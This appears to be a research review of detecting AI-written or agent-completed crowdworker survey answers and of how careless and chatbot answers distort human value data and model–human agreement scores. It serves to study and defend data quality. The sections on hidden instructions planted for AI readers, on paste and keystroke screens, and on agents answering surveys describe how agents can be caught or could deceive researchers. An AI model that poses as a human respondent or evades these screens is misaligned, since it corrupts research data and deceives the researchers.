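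Researchers who asked the same question before ChatGPT's release can use those old answers to measure a detector's false-positive rate. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on old application essays, and both rarely labelled one as AI. But GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted essays labelled "mixed" and accepted less confident verdicts. Some crowdworkers use a model only to improve their own draft. Counting only confident "AI" verdicts may miss that use, but relaxing the criteria will flag more people who wrote everything themselves.

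Detectors may also wrongly flag some groups more often than others. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* cites research reporting that detectors of GPT text are biased against non-native English writers. Newer classifiers may be less biased, but testing them on novels and well-known authors is a poor way to find out. In a study of values across countries, researchers using a biased detector would exclude people from some countries more often than others.

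### Human judgement

Many researchers rely on their own reading to spot model-written answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers said they had seen model-written ones. Of those 44 researchers, 64% had noticed an AI-like writing style and 43% had noticed overly fluent or generic answers. Researchers who rely on such signs don't know how many model-written answers they missed.

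Xu and Malkin had two people independently rate how likely it was that a model had written each answer. The raters agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Paste records or participants' own admissions had also flagged all but six (80%) of the participants the raters suspected, as well as 11 whom the raters accepted.

Human readers and classifiers can disagree about whether a model wrote an answer. In one dataset in *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026), a detector gave a 0% probability of AI authorship to ten answers that readers had found suspicious, and 100% to two that readers had judged legitimate. It could not analyse some short answers because they fell below its minimum length.

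Comparing answers across participants can reveal more than reading them one at a time. Xu and Malkin asked people whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected AI users, 16 named a scientist, and several chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 participants named a scientist. Flagging everyone who named a scientist would have a sensitivity of 35% and a false-positive rate below 1%. But Xu and Malkin noticed the pattern after collecting the data, and newer models may give different answers, so this screen would probably work less well in another survey.

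### Keystroke and paste records

A survey page can run a script that records key presses and pasting. These paradata show how text got into the form, so they are useful even when the answer is too short to classify.

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, published in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*, used keystroke records from 928 participants in three Prolific studies between May and July 2025. A script flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of their answer. The researchers then compared each flagged person's keystrokes with the final text to see whether that person could have typed it. They concluded that about 9% of participants had submitted text from elsewhere, despite measures to deter it.

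The flagged participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations but answered questionnaire scales less consistently. They were also more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant. Like the suspected AI users in the drone survey, they may have used a chatbot for the writing and clicked carelessly through the scales.

In simulations, this much undetected cheating shrank measured effects by 10% and raised the number of participants a study needs by up to 30%. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a 10% smaller effect alone requires about 23% more participants (1/0.9² ≈ 1.23).

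The keystroke comparison is good evidence that the text came from outside the form, but not that a chatbot wrote it. The study's preprint called the flagged answers AI-assisted, while the published version calls them consistent with AI assistance "or other forms of outsourced responding".

Flagging every paste would catch too many people in some surveys. In the drone survey, 31% of participants copied or pasted something at least once. Xu and Malkin therefore flagged only people who had both copied survey text and pasted outside text, or who had pasted at least as many times as there were open-ended questions. This rule avoids flagging someone who copies a word to look it up, but it still flags someone who drafts every answer in a word processor.

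Other paradata were less useful. Suspected AI users left the survey page more often than other participants, but a rule based on frequent switching classified only 80% of people correctly. Calling everyone human would have been right 77% of the time, because only 23% of participants were suspected AI users. The number of mouse clicks hardly differed between the groups.

Typing records can look different when an agent fills in the form. Xu and Malkin tested three commercial agents in February 2026. Gemini's agent refused to take the survey. Perplexity's agent left paste events, while Claude's left no keyboard events, which is suspicious when the form contains a written answer. The survey also asked whether respondents had used AI, and the agents answered yes in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed. None of the people flagged on Prolific had admitted using AI. The question is easy to add, but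 an agent set up to deceive researchers would presumably answer no.

Keystroke and paste records can't show who thought of the words, and they record nothing useful if a worker asks a chatbot for advice and then clicks a rating. Researchers also can't properly measure the sensitivity of these records, because they have no large set of real crowdworkers whose AI use they know for certain.

### Hidden instructions

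Researchers can add hidden instructions that only software reads, such as to use a particular word or give an unlikely answer. As in the seven-platform study, these can flag both agents and people who copy a whole question into a chatbot. WULab's *How to Detect and Safeguard Against AI in Online Surveys*, a guide for researchers at a university laboratory, recommends hidden instructions as one of several screens.

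These screens probably produce few false positives, because a sighted person cannot guess the hidden word. However, a blind participant's screen reader may read the text aloud, so a failure is not proof of model use. Sensitivity is harder to estimate. A hidden instruction misses a worker who asks a model for help only with a different question, and a model may not follow the instruction.

Rilla and colleagues used automated bot tests as well as the hidden word "hazelnut", and the hidden word flagged 1.6% of their participants. A basic version of reCAPTCHA, Google's test for bots, flagged 0.2% and a more advanced version flagged 2.7%, according to the news item *Nearly half of online survey responses may come from AI, study finds*. The participants' actual AI use was unknown, so these rates don't show which screen was most accurate.

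### Platform authenticity checks

Prolific offers two automated checks for studies built with the survey software Qualtrics. Its LLM check, released in May 2025, uses more than 15 kinds of behaviour, such as pasting and leaving the page, to assess whether a person wrote an open-ended answer. Gordon reports that 98.7% of its flags were correct in the company's tests, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%.

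The precision will be lower in most surveys. For both published figures to hold, nearly a third or more of the test answers must have been AI-assisted. If only 1% of a survey's answers are assisted, at most 63% of flags will be right, even if the check catches every assisted answer. The check's sensitivity can't be calculated from the two published figures.

The bot check, added in February 2026, looks for signs of an automated environment and covers every type of question. In Prolific's own small pilot, described earlier, it made no errors on 125 agent surveys and 124 human ones, according to Retraction Watch. Gordon's account also gives results for rival screens on the same survey, from which the last column of the table is calculated.

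| Screen | Agent surveys flagged | Human surveys wrongly flagged | Flags that would be right if 1% of respondents were agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific's bot check | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% | 19% |
| Qualtrics' reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% | 12% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% | 3% |
| Questions people should not be able to answer | 47% | 31% | 2% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% | 2% |
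| Consistency checks | 30% | 15% | 2% |

The 100% in the last column is uncertain because the pilot was small. The true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 2.4%, in which case only 30% of flags would be correct. Prolific also built one of the five agents.

Mouse tracking detected agents well without depending on a secret method. People moved the cursor more, and less directly, than the agents did. But Gordon notes that researchers probably have to set new thresholds for each survey, because the amount of movement depends on the number and layout of the pages.

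### Closed questions and peer prediction

Most data on human values consists of ratings and choices, which contain no text for a classifier to analyze. About half of the assisted submissions in the ChatGPT histories involved help with ratings or choices. A bot check may detect an agent that enters these answers, but it won't detect a person who asks a chatbot which option to choose.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that uses only the workers' answers. It builds on peer prediction, which scores a worker by how well their answers predict other workers' answers. Ordinary peer prediction fails if several workers copy the same chatbot, because their answers predict one another very well. The new method therefore gives a worker credit only for how much their answers improve predictions of other workers' answers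 when a model's answers are already known.

The requester first has a model label the same questions. The quantity to measure is then

I = Σₖ P(k) × Σ |P(a, b | k) − P(a | k) × P(b | k)|

Here k is the model's label and P(k) is how often the model gives it. Among the questions with label k, P(a, b | k) is the share on which one worker answers a and another answers b. The product P(a | k) × P(b | k) is the share expected if the two workers' answers were unrelated. The inner sum covers every pair of answers. If workers' answers are unrelated once the model's label is known, I is 0.

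To score one worker, the requester compares their answer to a question with another worker's answer to the same question, and adds a point if they agree. The requester then compares the first worker's answer with the other worker's answer to a different question that the model labelled the same way, and subtracts a point if those agree. The average over many comparisons is the score. Subtracting the agreement between different questions removes the credit a worker could get by always giving the common answer. (With more than two options, "agree" means that the two answers occur together more often than chance would predict.)

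Suppose a model labels 100 actions "wrong", and Maria and Tom judge the same actions carefully. They agree that 60 are wrong and 20 are acceptable, so they agree on 80% of the actions. They disagree on the other 20, and each calls ten of those wrong. Each says "wrong" 70% of the time, so their answers to two different actions would match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Maria's score is 0.80 − 0.58, or 0.22, which is half the value of I.

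Lena copies the model's answers, so she calls all 100 actions wrong. She agrees with Tom 70% of the time on the same action, and also 70% of the time when her answer about one action is compared with his answer about another. Her score is the difference between the two rates, which is 0. If another worker copies the same model, that worker and Lena agree on every comparison, so their score is 1 − 1 = 0. Someone who clicks at random also scores about 0.

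The method requires many similar questions, several workers on each, and workers who are alike enough for the requester to pool their answers. To work against any kind of cheating, it also requires the requester's model labels to account for nearly everything that copied answers have in common. Zhang and colleagues found that this condition generally did not hold, because even repeated runs of one model shared patterns that another run did not capture.

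A weaker condition is enough if cheaters simply copy a model or click at random on some questions. Careful workers' answers must be more closely related to each other, after controlling for the requester's labels, than copied answers are to careful ones or to other copied ones. This held in nearly every comparison when the requester used the same model as the cheater. The exception was GPT-4 on one dataset, where copied answers were slightly more closely related to each other than human answers were.

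Zhang and colleagues used two sets of real labels. In one, MTurk workers judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per question. In the other, workers recruited through Prolific said which of two chatbot answers they preferred, for 10,461 pairs. They replaced some workers with simulated cheaters, including up to 20% who copied a model's answers on every question. They also added simulated workers who clicked at random or mostly gave the majority answer.

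The table gives the AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5, when the cheaters copied GPT-4.

| Judgement | Agreement with other workers | Peer prediction without model labels | Peer prediction with model labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferred answer | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Adding the model's labels helped most on the preference task and only slightly on the others. When cheaters on the preference task copied a small model called Phi, however, an older statistical method that estimates each worker's error rate scored 0.97, compared with 0.93 for the new method. The new method's main advantage was that it rarely did badly, whatever the mix of cheaters.

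These results are promising for large labelling projects, but the simulated cheaters were unusually easy to catch because they copied everything. Even the heaviest users in the ChatGPT histories got help with only about 5% to 7% of their submissions. If Maria copied the model on a tenth of the actions, her score would drop only from 0.22 to 0.20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The five models in the experiments are also old, and the method is poorly suited to a short survey with one question on each of many subjects.

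Removing low scorers is also a problem when the labels will serve as a human reference, because it could make people seem less like the model, and more like one another, than they are. An honest worker who happens to agree with the model on everything gets the same score as Lena, and an honest worker whose views have little in common with other people's may too. The score is better used to choose which workers to look at more closely.

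### Privacy and unfair rejections

Detection requires researchers to monitor participants more closely. Xu and Malkin recorded what people typed, where they clicked and which internet addresses they used, and disclosed this in the consent form. A full keystroke record includes sentences that a participant typed and then deleted, which in a survey about morality might be admissions the person decided not to share. Monitoring could also make people less frank, which would damage the data that screening is meant to protect.

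WULab advises recording only metadata, such as whether someone typed or pasted, and checking that any use of IP addresses complies with European data protection law. Recording only metadata protects participants but makes flagged answers harder to verify. In one case, Xu and Malkin found "Ask ChatGPT" in pasted text only because they had recorded the text itself.

Rilla and colleagues warn that uncertain detection undermines confidence in decisions to exclude people and raises ethical concerns. Workers usually can't prove that they wrote their own answers, especially if the platform keeps its detection method secret. WULab recommends using several indicators and having a person review automated flags, but a reviewer who relies on writing style may repeat the classifier's mistake.

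Researchers can exclude an answer from the analysis and still pay for it. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including participants they suspected of using AI. At their rate of $1.25 for a five-minute survey, the 100 assisted answers in the 1% example would cost $125. Rejecting all 288 flagged answers would save about $113 of that, but would withhold about $248 from 198 people who had done nothing wrong.

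## How careless answers distort human value data

No screen removes every careless answer without also removing careful ones, so most datasets of human values contain some careless answers. Their effect depends on how the careless people answered, how one-sided opinion on the question is, and how the researcher measures agreement.

### Noise that looks like disagreement

Suppose a share c of respondents click at random on a yes/no question, and a share p of attentive people would say yes. Half of the random clickers also say yes, so the survey shows

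observed share = (1 − c)p + c/2

If 10% of respondents click yes or no at random, a view that 95% of people hold appears to have 90.5% support, and a view that 2% hold appears to have 6.8%. Of every 68 people who seem to hold the rare view, 50 clicked at random. If the careless respondents all say yes instead, the 2% view appears to have 11.8% support.

In a survey of values, careless answers look like moral disagreement. If 95% of people think an act is wrong, two people picked at random will disagree about it 9.5% of the time. If 10% of the answers are random, they will seem to disagree 17.2% of the time, so the question looks almost twice as contentious as it is.

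A researcher who knew c could reverse the formula:

p = (observed share − c/2) / (1 − c)

For rare views, however, a small error in c can greatly change the estimate. If 6.8% of the sample says yes, assuming c is 8% gives an estimated true share of 3.0%, while assuming 12% gives 0.9%. Researchers seldom know the rate of carelessness that precisely, even on a well-screened panel where it is only a few per cent.

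### Which measures of agreement suffer

Careless answers affect correlations between item averages the least. Random answers pull each average towards the midpoint of the scale by the same proportion. In the earlier example, people rated three acts −3, −1 and 2, and a model rated them −4, −2 and 1, which gave a correlation of 1. If 20% of people click at random on a scale from −4 to 4, the human averages become −2.4, −0.8 and 1.6. The correlation is still 1, although the gaps between the model and people, which were all one point, are now 1.6, 1.2 and 0.6. A high correlation, such as the 0.95 between GPT-3.5 and human raters, is therefore no evidence that the raters were paying attention.

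Random answers do increase sampling error. Suppose the true averages for a set of scenarios have a standard deviation of 1.5 on that scale, and attentive people's ratings of each scenario also have a standard deviation of 1.5. With ten raters per scenario, 20% random answers lower the correlation between the measured and true averages from about 0.95 to 0.90. With 50 raters, it falls only from 0.99 to 0.98.

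The correlation falls more when carelessness affects some questions differently from others. Suppose half of the questions ask whether an act is wrong, half ask whether it is acceptable, and 20% of people always say yes. The yes-sayers then add 20 points to the share who seem to think an act is wrong, but only on the questions that ask whether it is wrong. If attentive opinion varies across acts with a standard deviation of 30 points, a model that matched attentive people perfectly would correlate with the sample at only 0.92. Fatigue has a similar effect, because it pulls the averages of late questions towards the midpoint more than those of early questions.

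Even uniformly random answers change the measured distance between human and model answer distributions. If 95% of attentive people call an act wrong and a model always calls it wrong, the total variation distance is 0.05. If 10% of the human answers are random, it rises to 0.095. But if the model calls the act wrong in only 80% of runs, the same noise reduces the distance from 0.15 to 0.105. Random answers therefore make a model that always gives the majority answer look worse and an erratic model look better.

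Majority voting protects labels well. In the same example, a majority of five workers would choose the wrong label less than 1% of the time. But the four-out-of-five rule used for ETHICS would discard about 7% of such items instead of 2%, so the benchmark would lose some clear moral cases because they looked contested.

### A false human ceiling

Researchers often compare a model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other, which they treat as a ceiling. Suppose that on a set of yes/no questions, honest people agree with each other 85% of the time (h) and with the model 80% of the time (a). Any comparison that involves a random answer matches half the time. A comparison between two people has two chances of including a random answerer, while a comparison between a person and the model has only one:

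people with people = (1 − c)² × h + (1 − (1 − c)²) / 2

model with people = (1 − c) × a + c/2

With 20% random answerers, agreement between people falls to 72.4% and their agreement with the model falls to 74%, so the model seems to agree with people better than people agree with each other. In this example, that happens whenever more than about 14% of people answer randomly.

Scoring everyone against the majority answer does not solve the problem. The last two rows of the table are based on the assumptions that attentive people split 92 to 8 on every question, which produces the 85% agreement, and that enough people answer for the majority to be reliable.

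| Comparison | All honest | 20% answer at random |
|---|---|---|
| People with each other | 85% | 72.4% |
| Model with people | 80% | 74% |
| Average person with the majority answer | 92% | 84% |
| Model with the majority answer | 86% | 86% |

Even when everyone is attentive, a model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. A model that always gave the majority answer would agree with honest people 92% of the time, while they agree with each other 85% of the time. A model that beats the human figure may therefore be good at predicting majority opinion, or the people may have been careless, and it is impossible to tell which from the two percentages alone.

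The same ambiguity affects a formal test of whether a model can replace the people who label data, known as annotators. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend having at least three annotators label the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out one annotator at a time and checks, item by item, whether that person or the model is closer to the remaining annotators. Because the model costs less, it gets a head start, which Calderon and colleagues suggest setting at 0.1 for crowdworkers and 0.2 for experts. The model passes if, with the head start, it does significantly better than at least half of the annotators.

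With three annotators and a yes/no label, the test depends on the difference between the two agreement rates above. The model's rate is 5 points below that of honest people (80% against 85%) but 1.6 points above that of the careless sample. With a 10-point allowance, the model would need roughly 180 items for an even chance of beating a given honest annotator at the usual 5% significance level, before any correction for multiple comparisons. It would need only about 40 for the same chance against an annotator from the careless sample. The model is equally good in both cases, so the careless annotators alone make the test easier to pass.

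Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could misuse the test by deliberately choosing weak annotators. They ask researchers to report how well the annotators agree and, if agreement is low, to give the model a smaller head start and use more items. They also say that high disagreement among annotators makes a model less likely to pass. Both can be true, because noise makes each comparison less certain but also lowers the standard the model has to meet.

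In simulations, people and models guessed on a set share of items and gave the true label on the rest. When both guessed equally often, the model passed with a head start of 0.2 and fewer than 50 items, but not with a head start below 0.1. When the share of items people guessed on exceeded the model's by more than 0.3, the model could pass with no head start. Weak annotators therefore help a model pass most when it is far more consistent than they are, which is likely if many of them click at random.

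### The Holocaust poll

In December 2023, a widely reported opt-in poll found that 20% of American adults under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth." Pew Research Center repeated five of the poll's questions, with the same wording, in a January 2024 survey of 5,140 adults on its address-recruited panel (*Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, 2024). In that survey, 3% of adults under 30 agreed with the Holocaust statement, the same share as in every other age group.

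In the opt-in poll, 48% of young adults said that abortion should always be illegal or be legal only in special circumstances, compared with 23% on Pew's panel. Three random-sample surveys from earlier in 2023 had found that 26% to 28% of young people opposed legal abortion.

In an opt-in survey in February 2022, Pew Research Center asked people whether they were licensed to operate a class SSGN (nuclear) submarine. Among those who said they were under 30, 12% claimed the licence, as did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic. The true share of Americans with such a licence rounds to 0%. Some of the people who claimed it were probably neither young nor Hispanic, since Pew suggests that bogus respondents may say they belong to these groups because researchers often look for them.

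The formula for yes-sayers gives a rough estimate of how many bogus respondents it would take to produce the Holocaust result. If 3% of honest young people agreed with the statement and every bogus respondent did, about 18% of the supposed young adults would have to be bogus. If only half of the bogus respondents agreed, that share would rise to 36%. The abortion result would require at least 32%, even if every bogus respondent opposed legal abortion. These shares are large, but less surprising given how many people claimed to have a submarine licence.

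Pew did not identify the bogus respondents in the December poll, so this explanation is an inference. Honest people who join opt-in panels may also have different views from other young adults. But the submarine question shows that opt-in samples can produce false claims on a similar scale, and the abortion figure was far from those in several independent surveys.

Pew also says it would have worded the Holocaust question differently. People who are unsure tend to agree with whatever statement they read, "myth" is ambiguous, and some may give a provocative answer to express anger. These problems affected both surveys, so they don't explain the gap, but even the 3% could be too high. Young adults on Pew's panel were also less likely than older ones to say Israel has a right to exist, so better sampling did not remove every difference between age groups.

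If a value benchmark had used the opt-in figure of 20% as its human reference, a model that agreed with Holocaust denial at the same 3% rate as young people on Pew's panel would have seemed to underrepresent young Americans' views by 17 points. Training the model to match the reference would have made it agree almost seven times as often.

### Correlations that carelessness creates

Careless answers can create a correlation between two unrelated views. They can also hide real relationships, which is the effect researchers have traditionally expected, because random noise weakens correlations. Suppose 2% of attentive people accept one unusual moral claim and 2% accept another, independently of the first. If 10% of the sample clicks at random on both questions, a quarter of those careless respondents accept both claims. They make up nearly everyone who accepts both, and the correlation in the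 whole sample is 0.33.

The covariance (the part of a correlation that records how two answers vary together) shows when this happens. For two unrelated yes/no questions with true shares p₁ and p₂, random clicking produces

covariance = c(1 − c)(½ − p₁)(½ − p₂)

The covariance is zero if attentive people split evenly on either question. It is positive if both views are rare or both are common, and negative if one is rare and the other common. The effect is much stronger when careless people say yes to everything, which would raise the correlation in the example to 0.83.

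Credé (2010) showed in simulations that even a low rate of random answering can noticeably change correlations between questionnaire scores, especially when the questionnaires measure something very rare or very common. Someone who answers many questions at random gets a total score near the middle, which stands out if most people score near one end. According to Marjanovic, Struthers and colleagues (2014), a rate of 5% was enough to affect the size and direction of correlations.

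Careless answers can inflate the correlation between two scales when attentive people's averages lie away from the midpoints. Huang, Liu and Bowling (2015), in *Insufficient effort responding*, found this pattern in a personality questionnaire and a simulation, and showed how it could affect relationships between variables in a survey of employees. Many moral questions meet this condition because most people condemn theft and cruelty. Random clicking could therefore make it look as if people who excuse theft also tend to excuse cruelty, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that a model lacks a human pattern.

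In *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures*, Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues (2023) had 386 crowdworkers on MTurk and Prolific fill in questionnaires about mental health symptoms and then learn by trial and error which of three options was rewarded most often. The bogus items, one in each questionnaire, flagged 22% of the participants as careless, while only 7% did no better than chance on the learning task.

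The flagged participants averaged 10.2 on a scale of hypomania (a mild form of mania), compared with 3.9 for everyone else. Screening reduced the share of the sample that reached the clinical threshold from 13.0% to 4.0%, close to the general population's rate of about 5%. People who were careless throughout therefore seemed to have more symptoms and to learn worse, which created false correlations between symptoms and learning. Excluding people for careless questionnaire answers removed these correlations, but excluding them only for poor task performance worked less well.

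A larger sample makes a false correlation more likely to reach statistical significance, because it reduces random error but leaves the bias from careless answers unchanged. Careless participants answered the hypomania scale as consistently as attentive ones, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.84 in both groups. The careless participants tended to choose answers on the right-hand side of the screen, so a check for random clicking could have missed some of them.

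Sarna, Dar and Mazor (2026), in *Biased and inattentive responding contribute to apparent metacognitive biases in mental health*, reached a similar conclusion from several large datasets. They argue that published correlations between psychiatric traits and people's confidence in their own judgments may be largely due to inattention and to habits in using rating scales.

Data on rare groups are at particular risk. *Participant carelessness and fraud* (Chandler, Sisso and Shapiro, 2020) notes that online clinical research depends on participants being honest about whether they qualify. Suppose 1% of 10,000 people have a disorder and 2% of the others falsely claim to have it. The researcher then gets 100 genuine patients and 198 false ones. If the false patients also answer a moral survey carelessly, the disorder will seem to be associated with unusual values. Hill et al. (2025) cite Chandler's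 team for the warning that fraud can distort relationships within and between groups.

Carelessness can also shrink correlations. Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026), in *More than just noise*, gave 1,112 Turkish students a paper questionnaire about sustainable development, and 11.3% failed an instruction to choose "neutral". Excluding those students slightly increased the correlations with related attitudes. Some statements had reversed meanings, which pull the total score of someone who ignores the wording towards the middle. In the yes/no example, a real correlation of 0.5 between two evenly split questions would likewise shrink to 0.45 with 10% random answers. Researchers therefore have to consider how one-sided opinion is before assuming that carelessness made their result too small.

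### Telling error from disagreement

Asking a question more than once can separate random answers from sincere ones. If 100 of 1,000 people choose yes or no at random, and 18 of the other 900 sincerely hold an unusual view, then about 68 people will say they hold it when asked once, and 50 of those are random clickers. When asked twice, about 43 will say yes both times, including 25 random clickers. After five rounds, only about 21 will have said yes every time, and 18 of them are sincere.

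Few surveys have room for five repetitions, and people may remember their earlier answers. Repetition also fails to detect people who agree with everything, because they give the same answer each time. Pairs of opposite statements detect them better. *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk* (Kay, 2025) used 27 such pairs, including "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". A contradiction on one moral question is weaker evidence of carelessness, though, because a thoughtful person may be undecided or read the two versions differently.

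When many workers label the same items, researchers can estimate each worker's reliability from the pattern of labels. MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) is a well-known statistical model for this. It assumes that every item has one true label, and that each worker either gives that label or guesses. Workers differ in how often they guess and in which label they choose when guessing. The software estimates the true labels, uses them to estimate how often each worker guesses, and then re-estimates the labels with less weight on frequent guessers. It repeats these steps until the estimates stabilize.

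This works well for questions with a correct answer, such as whether a picture contains a dog. On moral questions, assuming one true label means counting sincere disagreement as error. Suppose a careful vegetarian disagrees with the majority on every question about eating animals, and these make up a fifth of a yes/no survey. Random guesses match the majority about half the time, so the model would estimate that this person guesses on about 40% of the questions and give their answers less weight on every topic.

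Researchers can reduce this risk by checking whether an annotator disagrees on all kinds of questions, like a random clicker, or on one subject and in one direction, like the vegetarian. They can also measure reliability on separate questions with known answers. Calderon and colleagues suggest using qualification test scores for this, and describe ways to give minority opinions more weight in subjective tasks. Their example is offensive language, where the only annotator who notices a problem often belongs to an underrepresented group.

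People's reasons can also show whether an odd answer was sincere. Curran and Hauser (2019) asked people to explain their answers to statements meant to catch careless respondents, and some gave valid reasons for answers that researchers would have treated as errors. A short follow-up question, such as "Why do you think so?", could similarly show whether someone sincerely holds a rare moral view. But chatbots can now write plausible reasons, and some people struggle to explain moral views they hold strongly. A relevant reason is therefore evidence that an answer was sincere, but a poor one is not enough to reject the answer.

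Deleting people because their moral answers are unusual is the worst way to clean the data. If the researcher removes all 68 people who said yes when asked once, the sample loses the 18 who sincerely held the unusual view but keeps the 50 random clickers who happened to say no. The human reference data then show complete agreement, and a model that never expresses the view appears to match people perfectly.

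Excluding people for failing attention checks on other questions is fairer. With the earlier check, which catches 60% of careless people and wrongly flags 5% of attentive ones, the apparent share holding the view falls from 6.8% to 4.1%. Excluding anyone who fails any of three such checks lowers it to 2.4%, close to the true 2%, if the checks' errors are independent and people with the unusual view pass as often as everyone else.

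That last condition may not hold, because people with minority views may fail checks more often than others. Researchers can limit the harm by setting the exclusion rule before they see any moral answers and by publishing results with and without the excluded people. If a minority view becomes much less common after exclusion, they can ask the remaining people who hold it the same question with the wording reversed before deciding whether the view belongs in the human reference.

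## How model-generated answers inflate model–human agreement

Random clicking usually lowers the percentage of human answers that a model matches. Answers that workers take from a chatbot tend to raise it.

Suppose a survey worker is asked whether it is wrong to read a partner's private messages. The worker pastes the question into a chatbot, which replies that it is, and the worker selects "wrong". The researcher records this as a human judgment. Later, someone puts the same question to a new language model, which was trained on much of the same text as the chatbot and gives the same answer. The match is counted as agreement between the new model and a person, although both answers came from language models.

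AI researchers already use "contamination" for a different problem, in which a model has seen a benchmark's questions and answers during training. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) studies that problem in machine translation. In such cases the human answers are genuine, but the model may be repeating them from memory. When workers secretly use chatbots, some of the "human" answers come from a model, even if the tested model has never seen the questions. Writing new questions and keeping them secret keeps them out of training data, but workers can still paste them into a chatbot.

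### The mixture formula

Let m be the share of answers in the human reference that came from a model. H is the tested model's agreement with answers that people gave themselves, and M is its agreement with the workers' chatbot. Then

observed agreement = (1 − m)H + mM

If a tested model agrees with 70% of human answers (H) and 95% of chatbot answers (M), the observed agreement is 77.5% when the chatbot's share of the answers (m) is 30%, but only 70.25% when it is 1%. The inflation is m(M − H), so it depends on the chatbot's share and on how much more the tested model agrees with the chatbot than with people. If the model agrees with the chatbot less than with people, the score falls. A model whose developers had corrected a moral error common among older chatbots could therefore score lower because of the correction.

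How much model-generated answers inflate model–human agreement depends on their share of the scored answers, which can be far lower than the share of workers or submissions that involved a chatbot.

The inflation also depends on which questions workers give to a chatbot. Suppose the tested model agrees with people 90% of the time on the easy half of a survey and 50% on the hard half, and with the chatbot 95% of the time on both. If 10% of all answers come from the chatbot and are spread evenly across the survey, they raise measured agreement by 2.5 percentage points. If workers use the chatbot only for the hard questions, the same number of answers raises it by 4.5 points.

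The formula applies to individual answers but not to majority labels. If 95% of people say "wrong", the chatbot says "acceptable" and a tenth of workers use the chatbot, "acceptable" rises from 5% to 14.5% of individual answers, but a majority of five workers still chooses it only about 2% of the time. Voting gives less protection on a contested question. If 70% of people say "wrong" and 30% of workers use the chatbot, "acceptable" rises from 30% to 51% of individual answers, and its chance of winning the vote rises from 16% to 52%.

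*Agreement Is Not Alignment* offers realistic values for H and M. On its 500 moral questions, three leading models matched the majority human verdict 88.3% to 88.9% of the time and matched each other 91.2% of the time. With a gap that small, agreement would be inflated by less than one percentage point even if models had written 30% of the reference answers.

The gap between model–human and model–model agreement is much wider for reasons than for verdicts. When annotators and models classified why an excuse was acceptable or not, for example because it was irrelevant or morally wrong, people and models agreed 53.7% of the time, while the leading models agreed with each other 76.7% of the time. If models wrote 30% of the annotators' answers, model–human agreement would rise from 53.7% to about 61%. These calculations are rough, because the verdicts were compared with majority labels and the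 53.7% also includes weaker open models. Still, they suggest that covert chatbot use would distort a benchmark of moral reasons far more than a benchmark of verdicts.

### Working back to the true score

A researcher who knew m and M could recover the agreement with real people:

H = (observed agreement − mM) / (1 − m)

The table shows the result for an observed agreement of 77.5%.

| Model-written share | M = 90% | M = 95% | M = 100% |
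|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 74.4% | 73.1% | 71.9% |
| 30% | 72.1% | 70.0% | 67.9% |
| 40% | 69.2% | 65.8% | 62.5% |

Errors of ten points in m and five points in M can therefore move the estimate by as much as 7.5 points. The real uncertainty may be greater, because the confidence intervals from the 2023 MTurk summarising experiment ran from 20% to 61%. With M at 95%, that range for m would put H between 50% and 73%.

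M is also hard to estimate. A researcher can ask several chatbots the same questions and compare their answers with the tested model's, but workers may have used other chatbots or older versions, or worded their prompts differently.

When few answers are model-written, the correction is small and uncertainty about m hardly affects it. For example, if the observed agreement is 70.25% and m is between 0% and 3%, H is between 69.5% and 70.25%.

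### When the better model scores lower

Contamination can change which of two models scores higher. Model A, from the earlier example, agrees with people 70% of the time (H) and with the workers' chatbot 95% of the time (M). Model B agrees with people slightly more often, at 72%, but with the chatbot only 75% of the time.

| Model-written share | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
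| 1% | 70.3% | 72.0% |
| 9.1% | 72.3% | 72.3% |
| 30% | 77.5% | 72.9% |

Model B is closer to people whatever the share of chatbot answers, m, but Model A scores higher once m exceeds about 9%. This threshold is B's lead on human answers divided by the sum of that lead and A's lead on chatbot answers, or 2/(2 + 20).

A very similar case occurred in machine translation. WMT, an annual conference that compares translation systems, commissioned a Czech reference translation of its 2020 English news test from a professional agency. The instructions banned machine translation, and the organisers had said they could detect edited machine output and would reject it, but they missed this case. Kloudová, Bojar and Popel (2021), in *Detecting Post-edited References and Their Effect on Human Evaluation*, found that the agency had produced most of the reference by editing the output of Online-B, one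 of the systems in the comparison. The agency admitted this after they investigated.

They hired two translators to produce new references and 18 people to rate the translations. The table compares Online-B with CUNI-DocTransformer, the best system according to WMT's own human raters. The first three rows give BLEU, a score based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with the reference.

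| Measure | Online-B | CUNI-DocTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, official reference | 41.1 | 35.9 |
| BLEU, first new reference | 31.1 | 36.5 |
| BLEU, second new reference | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| Human rating out of 10 | 5.6 | 7.4 |

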